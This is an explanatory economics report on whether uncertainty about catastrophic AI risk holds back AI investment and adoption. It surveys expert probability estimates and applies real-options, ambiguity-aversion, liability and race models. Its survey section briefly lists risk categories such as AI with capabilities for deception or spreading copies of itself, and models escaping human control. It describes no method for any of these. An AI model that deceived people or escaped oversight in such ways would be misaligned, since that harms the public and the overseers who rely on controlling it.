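# Whether uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk deters beneficial AI investment and deployment

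## The question and the concepts it needs

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes losses far larger than the responsible company could pay for, up to human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is. Economic theory supports two opposite predictions about how this risk affects investment. One is that people invest less when they face an unknown chance of an enormous loss, so society goes without useful technology. The other is that they keep investing, because a rival would take the gains if they paused and because owners are not legally liable for damage their firm cannot pay for. Which prediction fits AI depends a good deal on who is making the decision.

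The question concerns three kinds of decision. A developer (a company that builds AI models) decides how much to spend on a new model and when to release it. An investor decides whether to fund the developer, or the chips and data centres it needs. An adopter (a firm or public body that uses AI in its own work) decides whether to buy an AI system and how far to rely on it.

The same danger looks different to developers, investors and the organizations that use AI. A developer's engineers can change the odds of a disaster by testing for longer or building differently. A shareholder has little such influence but can spread money over many companies. A hospital can hardly affect the chance that some future model escapes human control; its managers worry about their patients, their regulator and the lawsuit that would follow a failure on their own wards. A fear that stops the hospital may therefore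 not affect the developer, and AI companies can attract large investments while their customers hesitate. For this reason, total spending on AI is not enough on its own to establish whether uncertainty deters investment and deployment.

### What counts as a catastrophic failure

In this report, a catastrophic AI failure is an AI-caused loss too large for the responsible firm or its insurers to pay, up to and including human extinction. The same loss may therefore be catastrophic for one company but not for another. A $2 billion court judgment would bankrupt most start-ups, but the largest technology companies earn about that much profit in a week or two.

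Everyday errors are not catastrophic failures in this sense. If a chatbot quotes a customer the wrong refund rule, the firm apologises, pays and carries on. Managers see enough of these errors to count and budget for them. Small losses can also add up to a very large total without becoming a catastrophic failure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites an FBI figure of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, but that total comes from a great many separate crimes, with and without AI, and no single firm is liable for it.

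Surveys need a fixed threshold instead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about harms on the scale of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. According to TechTarget, a trade publication, the high threshold led respondents to look beyond bias, isolated security incidents and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The survey's definition only partly overlaps with the one used here. For example, a $5 billion loss falls below the survey's threshold even though few firms could pay it, while a steep rise in inequality could meet the threshold even though nobody could charge the losses to a single firm.

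### How likely experts think it is

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts read one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate is 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development or spreading copies of itself. The experts thought practical and affordable precautions would reduce that chance to 12%, but the chance of catastrophe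 would still be 5% or more for all 24 risks.

These figures should not be added together, because one disaster could count under several of the overlapping risks. The team did not ask how likely it is that at least one of the risks occurs. The panel may also be biased towards worry, because some members nominated themselves and each rated only the risks they knew well.

Other groups, asked about worse outcomes, give very different numbers. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. It asked for one answer assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's answers without either assumption, alongside those of superforecasters,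 people with a record of accurate predictions. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled published AI researchers since 2016 about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied.

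| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk specialists | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | Saeri and colleagues |
| AI experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts | Over 10% of people die | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
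| AI experts | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts; superforecasters | At least 10% of people die | 2100 | 5%; 2.4% (medians) | Insider.gr |
| AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | No date | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) | Portfolio |

Much of the variation comes from the questions, which set different thresholds and dates, but people who answer the same question also disagree. In the December 2024 survey, the middle half of researchers' answers ran from 1% to 25%, according to the commentator Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* A year earlier, the middle 90% of 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their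 answers clustered tightly around 10%, probably because the models repeat published surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that wording shifts the answers substantially and that no expert has a track record of predicting AI that matches the full range of human abilities.

A finance director who multiplied a possible loss by the 1% figure and then by the 25% figure would get answers 25 times apart.

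### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, *Dark Speculation*, 2025). Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty and use the word "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known or measurable.

Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The open urn holds 50 of each colour, but the player isn't told the mix in the sealed urn. The player names a colour, picks an urn, draws one ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. Betting on the open urn involves risk, because the odds are known, while betting on the sealed urn involves Knightian uncertainty.

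Many people prefer the open urn whichever colour they have to bet on, and no single guess about the sealed urn can explain that. Avoiding the sealed urn when betting on red would mean they think red has less than a 50% chance there. Avoiding it when betting on black would mean they think the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Their choices instead reflect ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous with urns of this kind in 1961.

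AI catastrophe is much closer to the sealed urn. A company testing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases. There are no past AI catastrophes to count. Carpenter and colleagues think the position is worse than Knight's because nobody can list everything that might go wrong; the urn may contain colours that no one has thought of. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in a September 2026 interview, and added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

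Whether investment falls depends on how people actually choose, and in Ellsberg's urn experiments many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. Some decision theorists would object that anyone who has to choose is acting on some probability, and that a rough estimate of 10% should be treated like any other 10%. That may be sound advice, even though many people don't follow it.

The boundary between measurable and unmeasurable risks can also move. Saeri and colleagues note that cybercrime has a history to anchor an estimate, while AI whose goals conflict with its makers' does not. Insurers currently find AI hard to price, but Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write detailed disaster scenarios for underwriters to price, much as American insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

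### Expected loss and spread

People often say "uncertainty" when they mean that the danger has grown. These are different changes, and they can affect a decision differently.

Suppose a hypothetical project brings in $80 million and has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. Its expected loss is the probability times the damage, or $50 million. To an owner who would pay for all the damage, the project is worth $80 million minus $50 million, or $30 million. If the chance of disaster rises to 3%, the expected loss becomes $150 million and the project is worth minus $70 million. The owner should then drop it, and the expected loss explains why without a theory of ambiguity.

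If half the experts say the chance is zero and half say 2%, the spread is wider but the average is still 1%, and an owner who goes by averages still values the project at $30 million. An ambiguity-averse owner who plans for the worst credible figure will use 2%, calculate an expected loss of $100 million, and turn down a project that is worth having on average. A wide spread can also make it worthwhile to postpone spending that the owner could never recover. Economists call the gain from postponing the option value of waiting.

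Even sincere fear of AI disasters is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty deters investment, because people who are afraid may simply expect large losses. Uncertainty and expected losses also call for different remedies. Better information could persuade an owner to approve a project they had refused because the odds were unclear, but if the chance of disaster really is 3%, it will only confirm the refusal.

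### Who bears the loss

So far the owner has paid for everything. In practice, much of the damage would be an externality, a harm that falls on people other than whoever causes it. If a model helped someone make and release a dangerous virus, most of the victims would never have dealt with the developer. The experts Saeri and colleagues questioned rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments as the most responsible for dealing with them. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

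Limited liability is the rule that owners can lose no more than they put into a firm, so damages beyond its assets go unpaid. If the firm in the example owns $1 billion, it can pay only a fifth of a $5 billion loss, so its expected payment is $10 million and the project is worth $70 million to its owners. If the disaster becomes ten times rarer and ten times larger, society's expected loss is still $50 million, but the firm's expected payment drops to $1 million. The wider spread of outcomes makes the project more attractive to the owners who decide on it. Limited liability protects only their money, so they would still die in an extinction like everyone else.

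In this report, a beneficial AI project is therefore one whose expected benefits to society exceed its expected harms, including the small chance of a very large harm. A profitable project may not meet this definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives estimates of both benefits and harms for AI progress in general. The median expert on its panel expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If that gap lasted fifty years, rapid progress would save about 58 million lives. The panel's estimates for 2100 also put the chance of an AI catastrophe 8 percentage points higher under rapid progress. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, that increase would amount to roughly 65 million expected deaths.

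This arithmetic is crude because it leaves out every other benefit and harm and treats median guesses as averages. Still, it suggests that the judgment on rapid progress as a whole could depend on a few percentage points that nobody can measure. A single application, such as a tool that reads X-rays, is usually much easier to judge because it adds little to the wider danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the developer Anthropic, personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% but considers the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

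### The main views

The main views on the question often concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Those who think that uncertainty deters expect firms and funders to postpone or abandon useful projects until they know more. Sceptics reply that it fails to deter the people who cause the risk. Their strongest examples are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25%, and Elon Musk of xAI, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both.

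Others hold that some delay is desirable because the public would bear most of the damage. AI researchers have been divided on this. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey 34% favoured faster progress than at present and 34% favoured slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced models. Still others believe that verified safety, or an arrangement to share the losses, would bring in investment that fear now holds back. British and French ministers came close to this position in their foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025): "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety".

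## Why uncertainty can hold investment back

Even a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about average results, can gain by postponing a worthwhile AI project if it can't recover the money once it's spent and expects to know more later. Economists developed this argument in the 1980s for factories, mines and oil fields, and it fits some AI decisions much better than others.

A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant. Its owner can sell it to another steel company, but if demand for steel has collapsed, no buyer will pay much. Computers also resell for well below their purchase price. A hospital that connects an AI system to its patient records and retrains its staff has even less to sell if it later abandons the system.

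### The value of learning first

Suppose a firm can spend $100 million that it cannot recover on an AI project. There is a 95% chance that the system is safe, in which case the project is worth $130 million. There is a 5% chance that it fails disastrously, in which case the project is worth nothing and the firm owes $300 million in damages. (The public's losses could be far larger than the damages the firm would pay.) The firm discounts future money at 10% a year, so it divides next year's figures by 1.1 to get their value today.

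Investing now yields, in millions of dollars:

0.95 × 130 − 0.05 × 300 − 100 = 8.5

Business schools usually teach managers to invest whenever the expected value exceeds the cost, and by that rule the firm should go ahead. But suppose it can wait a year and will know by then whether the system is safe. If it is safe, the firm invests and gains $30 million. If not, the firm walks away and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth:

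0.95 × 30 / 1.1 = 25.9

The firm waits, even though investing today would be profitable. If it expected to learn nothing during the year, it would face the same gamble a year later, worth 8.5 / 1.1 = 7.7 today, and would do better to invest now. The danger is the same in both cases, but the firm waits only if it expects to learn something.

Even if a year of testing would expose only one in twenty of the systems that are going to fail, waiting would still be slightly better than investing now, because waiting costs this firm so little. If the project would have earned more than $17.4 million during the year, the firm would invest at once, even if testing would expose every system that is going to fail.

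A hospital can learn a lot in a year by watching other hospitals use a diagnostic system. But a developer that worries about losing control of a much more capable model may learn little by waiting if the evidence appears only once somebody builds the model. Investors' reasons to hold back also differ. A shareholder in a listed company has less reason to wait than a lender who finances a data centre for fifteen years, because the shareholder can sell quickly, though perhaps at a loss.

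### The bad news principle

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this reasoning into a rule. A firm should invest now only if delay would cost more than the expected regret from investing, which is the size of the possible mistake multiplied by the chance that next year's news reveals it. In the example, delay costs $0.8 million, the difference between $8.5 million and $7.7 million. The mistake would cost $400 million (the investment plus the damages), and a 5% chance of it a year from now is an expected loss of $18.2 million in today's money, so the firm does much better to wait.

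Good news gives investors no reason to regret having invested. Bernanke (1983) called the result the "bad news principle", which says that for a given current return, only the severity of possible bad news affects the willingness to invest now.

An example from Pindyck illustrates this. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% interest rate, building now is worth $300, while waiting and building only if the price rises is worth $386, or $86 more. If the higher price were $200 instead of $150, both strategies would be worth $250 more, so waiting would still be better by $86. But if the lower price were $25 instead of $50, the advantage of waiting would grow to $211.

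Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that the profits that follow good news don't affect when a firm invests, because the firm collects them whether it builds now or later. A regulation that cuts only very high profits therefore makes a project less valuable without changing the point at which firms invest. Dixit and Pindyck, whose 1994 textbook brought the theory together, had found the same for a price ceiling. For AI, this suggests that a tax on exceptional profits would delay investment less than the threat of a ban.

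The principle is weaker when waiting also delays the payoff. In the AI example, waiting delays the whole $130 million by a year. If a safe system were worth more than about $332 million, the loss from that delay would exceed the expected regret, and the firm would invest immediately. A developer that hopes to earn several times its costs may have little reason to wait, even if it takes the danger seriously.

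People seem to follow the principle at least roughly. In the laboratory study *Investment under Uncertainty*, students and professional traders faced investment choices of this kind, and their decisions broadly fitted the theory.

### The investment threshold

In the examples so far, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. In practice, a project's value keeps changing, so there is always something more to learn. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, asked how valuable a project should be before a firm stops waiting. Their answer for a project with a fixed cost is:

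V* = I × β / (β − 1)

Here I is the sunk cost and V* is the lowest project value at which the firm should invest. The number β is always above 1 and comes from:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

Here, r is the risk-free interest rate, σ is how much the project's value typically fluctuates in a year, and δ is the yearly cost of waiting as a share of the project's value. That cost includes the profits the firm forgoes and any customers it loses to a rival while it waits.

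The derivation treats the right to invest as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the project is worth V, this right is worth a × V^β, where a is a constant. At the threshold V*, the value of the right must equal the firm's gain from investing, V* − I. Both must also rise at the same rate as V increases, because otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. Solving these two conditions together gives the formula.

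With r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until a project that costs $100 million is worth $200 million. If σ is 30%, the threshold rises to about $276 million. Pindyck considers fluctuations of 20% or 30% a year conservative for many projects. But a high cost of waiting lowers the threshold towards the cost of the project.

Unlike ordinary fluctuations, the risk of a catastrophe makes waiting less valuable, because the disaster may destroy the opportunity to invest as well. In an earlier version of their paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) let the project's value drop to zero without warning, at an average rate of λ times a year. They found that this has the same effect as adding λ to the rate at which the firm discounts the future, and that the project then needs to be worth a smaller multiple of its cost before the firm invests.

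Disasters still don't encourage investment, because the possibility of one also makes the project less valuable, so the project has to earn more each year to reach even the lower multiple. The table applies the result to a project that costs $100 million, with the same 4% interest rate and 20% fluctuations, and with profits that neither grow nor shrink on average until a disaster happens. In the last column, the firm also owes $300 million when the disaster happens, and its total cost includes the expected damages.

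| Average yearly rate of disaster | Required value as a multiple of total cost | Yearly profit needed, no damages | Yearly profit needed, with damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 1% | 1.9 | $9.3 million | $14.9 million |
| 5% | 1.6 | $14.4 million | $38.3 million |

At a 1% disaster rate with damages, the profit needed to invest is $6.9 million higher than it would be without any disaster. About $4 million of that increase covers the larger expected loss, and a firm that could not wait would also require it. The other $2.9 million comes from the option to wait. So if a firm learns nothing by waiting about when the disaster will come, the expected loss discourages investment more than the uncertainty does.

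The result changes if the danger grows while average prospects stay the same. In the 5% case without damages, the required multiple rises from 2 to 3 if profits grow just fast enough in disaster-free years to make up for the disasters. Deopa and Rinaldo (2019) found the same pattern in a more detailed model in *Firm Decisions under Jump-Diffusive Dynamics*. When they held average growth fixed, more frequent sudden losses always widened the range of conditions in which firms did nothing.

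In a test of the model on 403 listed British companies, those that faced more volatility and more sudden jumps in business conditions increased investment less when demand improved. Such jumps include the arrival of a competitor, a new regulation or a chief executive's resignation. This is good evidence that sudden shocks can make firms cautious, but it comes from shocks that companies usually survive.

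### How a catastrophe reaches a firm's profits

An AI catastrophe affects these calculations only if it costs the firm money. Courts may order the firm to pay damages, customers may leave, or a government may ban or suspend the technology, perhaps for every company that uses it. The next table keeps the 5% chance of disaster from the first example and changes only what the disaster does to the firm.

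| What happens in the bad case | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The project is worth nothing and the firm owes $300 million | $8.5 million | $25.9 million |
| A ban makes the project worthless, but the firm owes nothing | $23.5 million | $25.9 million |
| Half the customers leave, so the project is worth $65 million | $26.8 million | $25.9 million |

The risk of having to pay damages gives the firm a strong reason to wait. The risk of a ban gives it a weak one, which would disappear if a year's delay cost another $2.5 million. The risk of losing half its customers isn't enough to delay the project. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why firms that don't expect to pay for the harm they cause may have much less reason to wait.

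A careful company can reduce its own chance of causing an accident, but a ban, unlike damages, could still apply to it after a careless competitor's accident. The company also has to guess how the government would respond. After a serious accident, ministers might suspend a single product, halt a whole class of systems for two years or do nothing.

Nancy Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2016) models firms that expect a one-time change in tax policy but don't know what it will be. The firms postpone projects until the government decides, then carry them out in a burst. An AI moratorium of uncertain length could have the same effect. Even if regulators eventually allowed the technology back on generous terms, firms might spend very little on it while they waited.

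Bernanke gives an example of this kind of uncertainty stopping investment across a whole economy. Oil exporters unexpectedly form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors in an importing country can buy machines that use a lot of energy, which will pay off if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which will pay off if it survives. Many buy neither and wait until the cartel's future is clearer. Similarly, if an AI accident led to a ban on AI diagnosis, a hospital that didn't know whether the ban would last might hesitate both to buy the software and to train more radiologists.

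In the oil example, the effect ends once people know whether the cartel will last, and investment recovers. Bernanke adds that uncertainty has no effect on the decision to invest if nobody expects that uncertainty to shrink soon. A government could therefore shorten the pause in investment by announcing in advance what it would do after an accident. Pindyck argues that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax breaks or lower interest rates. But a credible promise of a permanent ban would not encourage investment.

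Uncertainty can also keep old projects going. Pindyck describes copper mines that opened in the 1970s, when prices were high, and stayed open in the mid-1980s, when inflation-adjusted prices were at their lowest since the Great Depression. Closing a mine and reopening it later is expensive, so the owners kept the mines running in case prices recovered. The owner of a finished data centre would have similar reasons to keep it open after an AI accident, if the law allowed it, so new projects would suffer before existing ones.

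### Models of AI investment

Only a few economists have applied this theory to AI. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. The company pays for research year after year. The profit it could make by launching its current system jumps after a breakthrough and drops suddenly after a backlash, and both occur at unpredictable times. The company launches when that profit reaches a threshold, which contains the same β / (β − 1) multiple.

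Backlashes can also come after the launch. Consumers may turn against the system, or a government may restrict it or nationalise the company. Gries and Naudé found that more frequent jumps have no fixed effect on the launch date. If breakthroughs are frequent and large enough to outweigh backlashes, the company launches sooner. It might release an imperfect and possibly unsafe prototype because the commercial prospects are so good. They suggest that governments could counter this by threatening profits after launch, which would give the company a reason to wait until its system was good enough.

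They conclude that AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, leaving it to governments or a few very large firms. That may be right, but they can't establish it from their model, because they did not estimate the cost of the research or the frequency of the jumps. Their historical examples also involve technology that disappointed people rather than technology that caused a disaster. AI funding fell in the 1970s after a critical British report, and hundreds of AI companies went bankrupt when the expert systems of the 1980s proved too expensive.

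*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm adopting AI, which can deploy a system fully, run a small pilot or wait. If it deploys, it pays a sunk cost and starts earning at once, but it is tied to today's technology and captures only part of any later improvement. If it waits, it pays nothing and can deploy next period if AI has become good enough. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing directly, but it teaches the firm how to use AI, which makes a later deployment more profitable.

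Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and piloting more valuable. A firm that does either can deploy later if AI improves a lot and decline if it improves only a little. The value of deploying now doesn't change, because the good and bad surprises average out.

Tewari illustrates this with a case in which AI capability is expected to rise from 1 to 1.8. If an installed system captures only a fifth of the improvement, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If it captures four-fifths, full deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. The units are illustrative, and he doesn't present the values as estimates of real returns. In his model, faster progress makes AI more valuable but can make buying it today less attractive, which he calls the AI waiting paradox.

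Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that his subject could affect the value of its holdings. A more important limitation is that his model covers uncertainty about how quickly AI will improve, but not about catastrophe. In the model, a company can lose no more on a pilot than it spent. That is reasonable for software that sorts invoices, but a trial of a system that could cause a disaster might itself cause one.

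There is some evidence that firms delay investment when they are uncertain. Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that companies whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after the public launch of a widely used AI assistant in late 2022. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty and the option to wait. The finding supports the theory that uncertainty delays investment, but a company may postpone an investment because it doesn't know how AI will affect its business, without considering catastrophic risk.

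### When the probabilities are unknown

So far the firm has known that the chance of disaster is 5%. Suppose it knows only that the chance lies somewhere between 1% and 9%. A firm that goes by averages will still use 5%. An ambiguity-averse firm that plans for the worst credible figure will use 9%. It then values investing now at:

0.91 × 130 − 0.09 × 300 − 100 = −8.7

If the ambiguity-averse firm will learn the truth within a year, waiting is worth 0.91 × 30 / 1.1 = 24.8, so it has a stronger reason to wait than the firm that uses the average of 5%. The difference between them matters more when they would learn nothing by waiting a year. The firm that uses the average invests now, but the ambiguity-averse firm refuses, and will refuse again next year unless it gets better information. Ambiguity aversion can therefore block a project indefinitely when the option to wait would not delay it.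 This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect that fear of AI catastrophe deters some investment, because nobody expects to measure the probability soon.

Ambiguity aversion can also encourage investment, because waiting may carry risks with unknown odds. For the firm that faces a 5% chance of a ban but no damages, investing now is worth $23.5 million and waiting is worth $25.9 million. Suppose the firm needs a particular site with a power connection, and the chance of losing that site within a year is somewhere between zero and 15%. A firm that uses the average of 7.5% values waiting at $24.0 million and still waits. An ambiguity-averse firm uses 15%, values waiting at $22.0 million and invests immediately. Both firms would learn the same things by waiting, but the ambiguity-averse firm gives more weight to the risk of losing the site.

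Nishimura and Ozaki's *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2007) models the general problem with a firm that considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each choice by the worst of them. In the model, greater uncertainty of this kind lowers the value of an investment opportunity, whereas greater measurable risk raises it.

In the case without disasters, the threshold formula required a yearly profit of $8 million before the firm would invest $100 million. If ambiguity leads the firm to plan for profits that shrink by 2% a year, the project has to be worth only about 1.6 times its cost, down from 2 times, because an opportunity that may shrink is less worth holding on to. But the project is also worth less, so the yearly profit the firm needs rises to about $9.5 million. In this case, ambiguity delays investment even though it makes waiting less valuable.

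### Where the case for waiting is weakest

In theory, a firm has a reason to wait if information arrives with time, but often it has to spend money to get that information. Pindyck describes work by Roberts and Weitzman on projects with several stages, each of which reveals more about the finished project's value. The early stages can be worth paying for even when the project as a whole looks like a loss.

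He illustrates this with another version of the widget factory, which costs $1,200 and must be built this year or never. On average, the firm would lose $100 by building it. But for $50, the firm can find out whether the price of widgets will rise or fall, and build only if it will rise. The factory would then make a profit of $400. Since the chance of a rise is one half, the firm can expect to make $200 on average, or $150 after paying for the research. If the firm already knew the future price, it would have no reason to pay for the research.

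By the same reasoning, an immediate and completely reliable safety test for the AI project would be worth up to $20 million to a firm that would otherwise invest blindly. If the test cost less than about $2.6 million, it would also be better than waiting a year for free information. Uncertainty about safety can thus increase spending on research and testing while delaying full deployment, so total AI spending may not show the delay.

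Whether uncertainty delays investment depends partly on whether a firm can learn about the risk without building the project. In a separate study of projects with uncertain costs, Pindyck finds that a firm has a reason to start when difficulties appear only during construction, since waiting won't reveal them, but a reason to wait when the uncertainty comes from changes in outside conditions. He applies this distinction to decisions to start or continue building nuclear power plants in the 1980s. A developer that thinks it can learn how to control advanced AI only by building more advanced AI will likewise see a reason to start.

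Small steps help only if the firm can stop or reverse them. A developer can usually correct a minor update to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. *Real Option AI* (2025) includes this difference in its theory of how a firm times releases. The firm issues reversible patches under some conditions and makes larger, less reversible changes under others, and it stops releasing updates just before a major change. These predictions are theoretical, but they suggest that a developer could keep releasing minor updates while holding back a major one.

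Uncertainty deters investment more when projects take a long time to build. Pindyck describes a model he built with Majd in which a company can pause a project partway through but can build only at a limited speed. The longer the project takes, the more valuable it has to look before the company will continue, because more can change before it earns anything. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to hold back large data centres than software trials.

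Uncertainty can also make companies more valuable while they invest less. In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell and became harder to predict. Oil companies spent less on developing fields but paid more than ever for offshore drilling leases. They could use the leases if prices recovered, and the most they could lose was what they had paid for them. Someone who buys shares in an AI developer is partly buying a similar right, to profits from products that do not yet exist. Investors may therefore pay a high price for the developer while hospitals and banks put off buying its systems.

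## Why it may not hold developers back

The firm in the earlier example waited because it would have to pay for a disaster and because its opportunity would still be there a year later. An AI developer may have neither reason to wait. A catastrophic failure would cost far more than the developer owns, so it could not pay for most of the damage, and a rival may launch first if it waits. In several recent economic models, developers in this position go ahead, sometimes even when they expect to lose by doing so. In other models built on similar ideas, developers stop once the danger is great enough.

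### Damage that a developer cannot pay for

In 1986, the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem, in which lawsuits deter a firm less because it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell showed that such firms have reason to take too little care and to take up dangerous activities too readily. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the cover would pay for damage they would never have paid for themselves.

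A firm with assets A that might cause harm H chooses its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. Extra testing would cost $20 million and halve that chance. Testing would prevent $25 million of expected damage, so the benefit to society exceeds the cost. But the developer can lose only its $1 billion, so testing would reduce its own expected loss by just $5 million, and it skips the tests. If the possible damage were $50 billion, testing would prevent $250 million of expected damage but still reduce the developer's expected loss by only $5 million.

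How careful a developer is depends partly on the legal rule. The developer in this example faces strict liability, meaning it pays whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had skipped precautions that a court considers reasonable. Testing would then remove its whole expected payment of $10 million, so it would run any required test that cost less than that. Negligence rules can therefore keep some firms careful even when those firms couldn't pay for all the harm. But a court has to know what reasonable care looks like, which is difficult when the technology is new.

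Extinction is a more extreme case. A company is worth nothing to its shareholders whether it goes bankrupt or humanity dies out, so a manager who maximises expected profit will treat the two outcomes as equally bad. After extinction, nobody would be left to award or collect damages. Fear for their own lives may restrain managers and shareholders, but they would also die if a rival caused the disaster.

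Developers that don't pay for all the harm they cause don't always take too much risk, because they also miss out on much of the benefit they create. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a developer without competitors would release a risky system at the right time for society only when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of its customers' gains to its profit. For example, a developer that pays for a fifth of the harm would get the timing right if its customers gained four times as much as it earned. If they gained less, it would be too willing to release.

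### What a rival changes

Suppose the firm with the $100 million project has a rival that would take 10% of the $130 million prize if the firm waited. A safe system would then be worth $117 million next year, and waiting would be worth, in millions of dollars:

0.95 × 17 / 1.1 = 14.7

Investing now is still worth $8.5 million to a firm that pays full damages, so that firm waits. It is worth $23.5 million to a firm that never pays damages, so that firm invests.

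| | No rival (waiting is worth $25.9 million) | Rival takes 10% (waiting is worth $14.7 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays full damages (investing now is worth $8.5 million) | Waits | Waits |
| Firm pays no damages (investing now is worth $23.5 million) | Waits | Invests now |

In this example, a firm without a rival prefers to wait even if it would pay no damages, because a failed system would still waste its $100 million. But a firm that would pay no damages invests at once if a rival would take more than about 2% of the prize, while a firm that would pay in full waits unless the rival would take about 15%. If the rival would take 10%, the firm waits as long as it would have to pay at least $176 million of the $300 million in damages, so partial liability can be enough to make it wait.

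Competition also raises the amount a firm has to learn to make waiting worthwhile. With a rival taking 10%, the firm that pays full damages gains from waiting only if a year of testing would expose about two-thirds of the systems that are going to fail, up from one in twenty without the rival. A developer that expected testing to expose fewer would go ahead even if it expected to pay full damages.

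### A race in which the size of the disaster drops out

In these examples, a firm that waits avoids the disaster. In *The Suicide Region* (2025; revised in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*), finance researcher David Tan models two rivals racing to deploy AGI, where waiting offers no such protection. He has countries in mind, chiefly the United States and China, but he also uses AI companies as examples.

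The rival that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability p the AI is safe, and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise, a disaster costs each rival D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p)D

The follower suffers the disaster even though it did nothing to cause it. Each rival would rather lead than follow if the leader's payoff is higher. Since (1 − p)D appears in both payoffs, it cancels, and racing starts when:

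V = I / p

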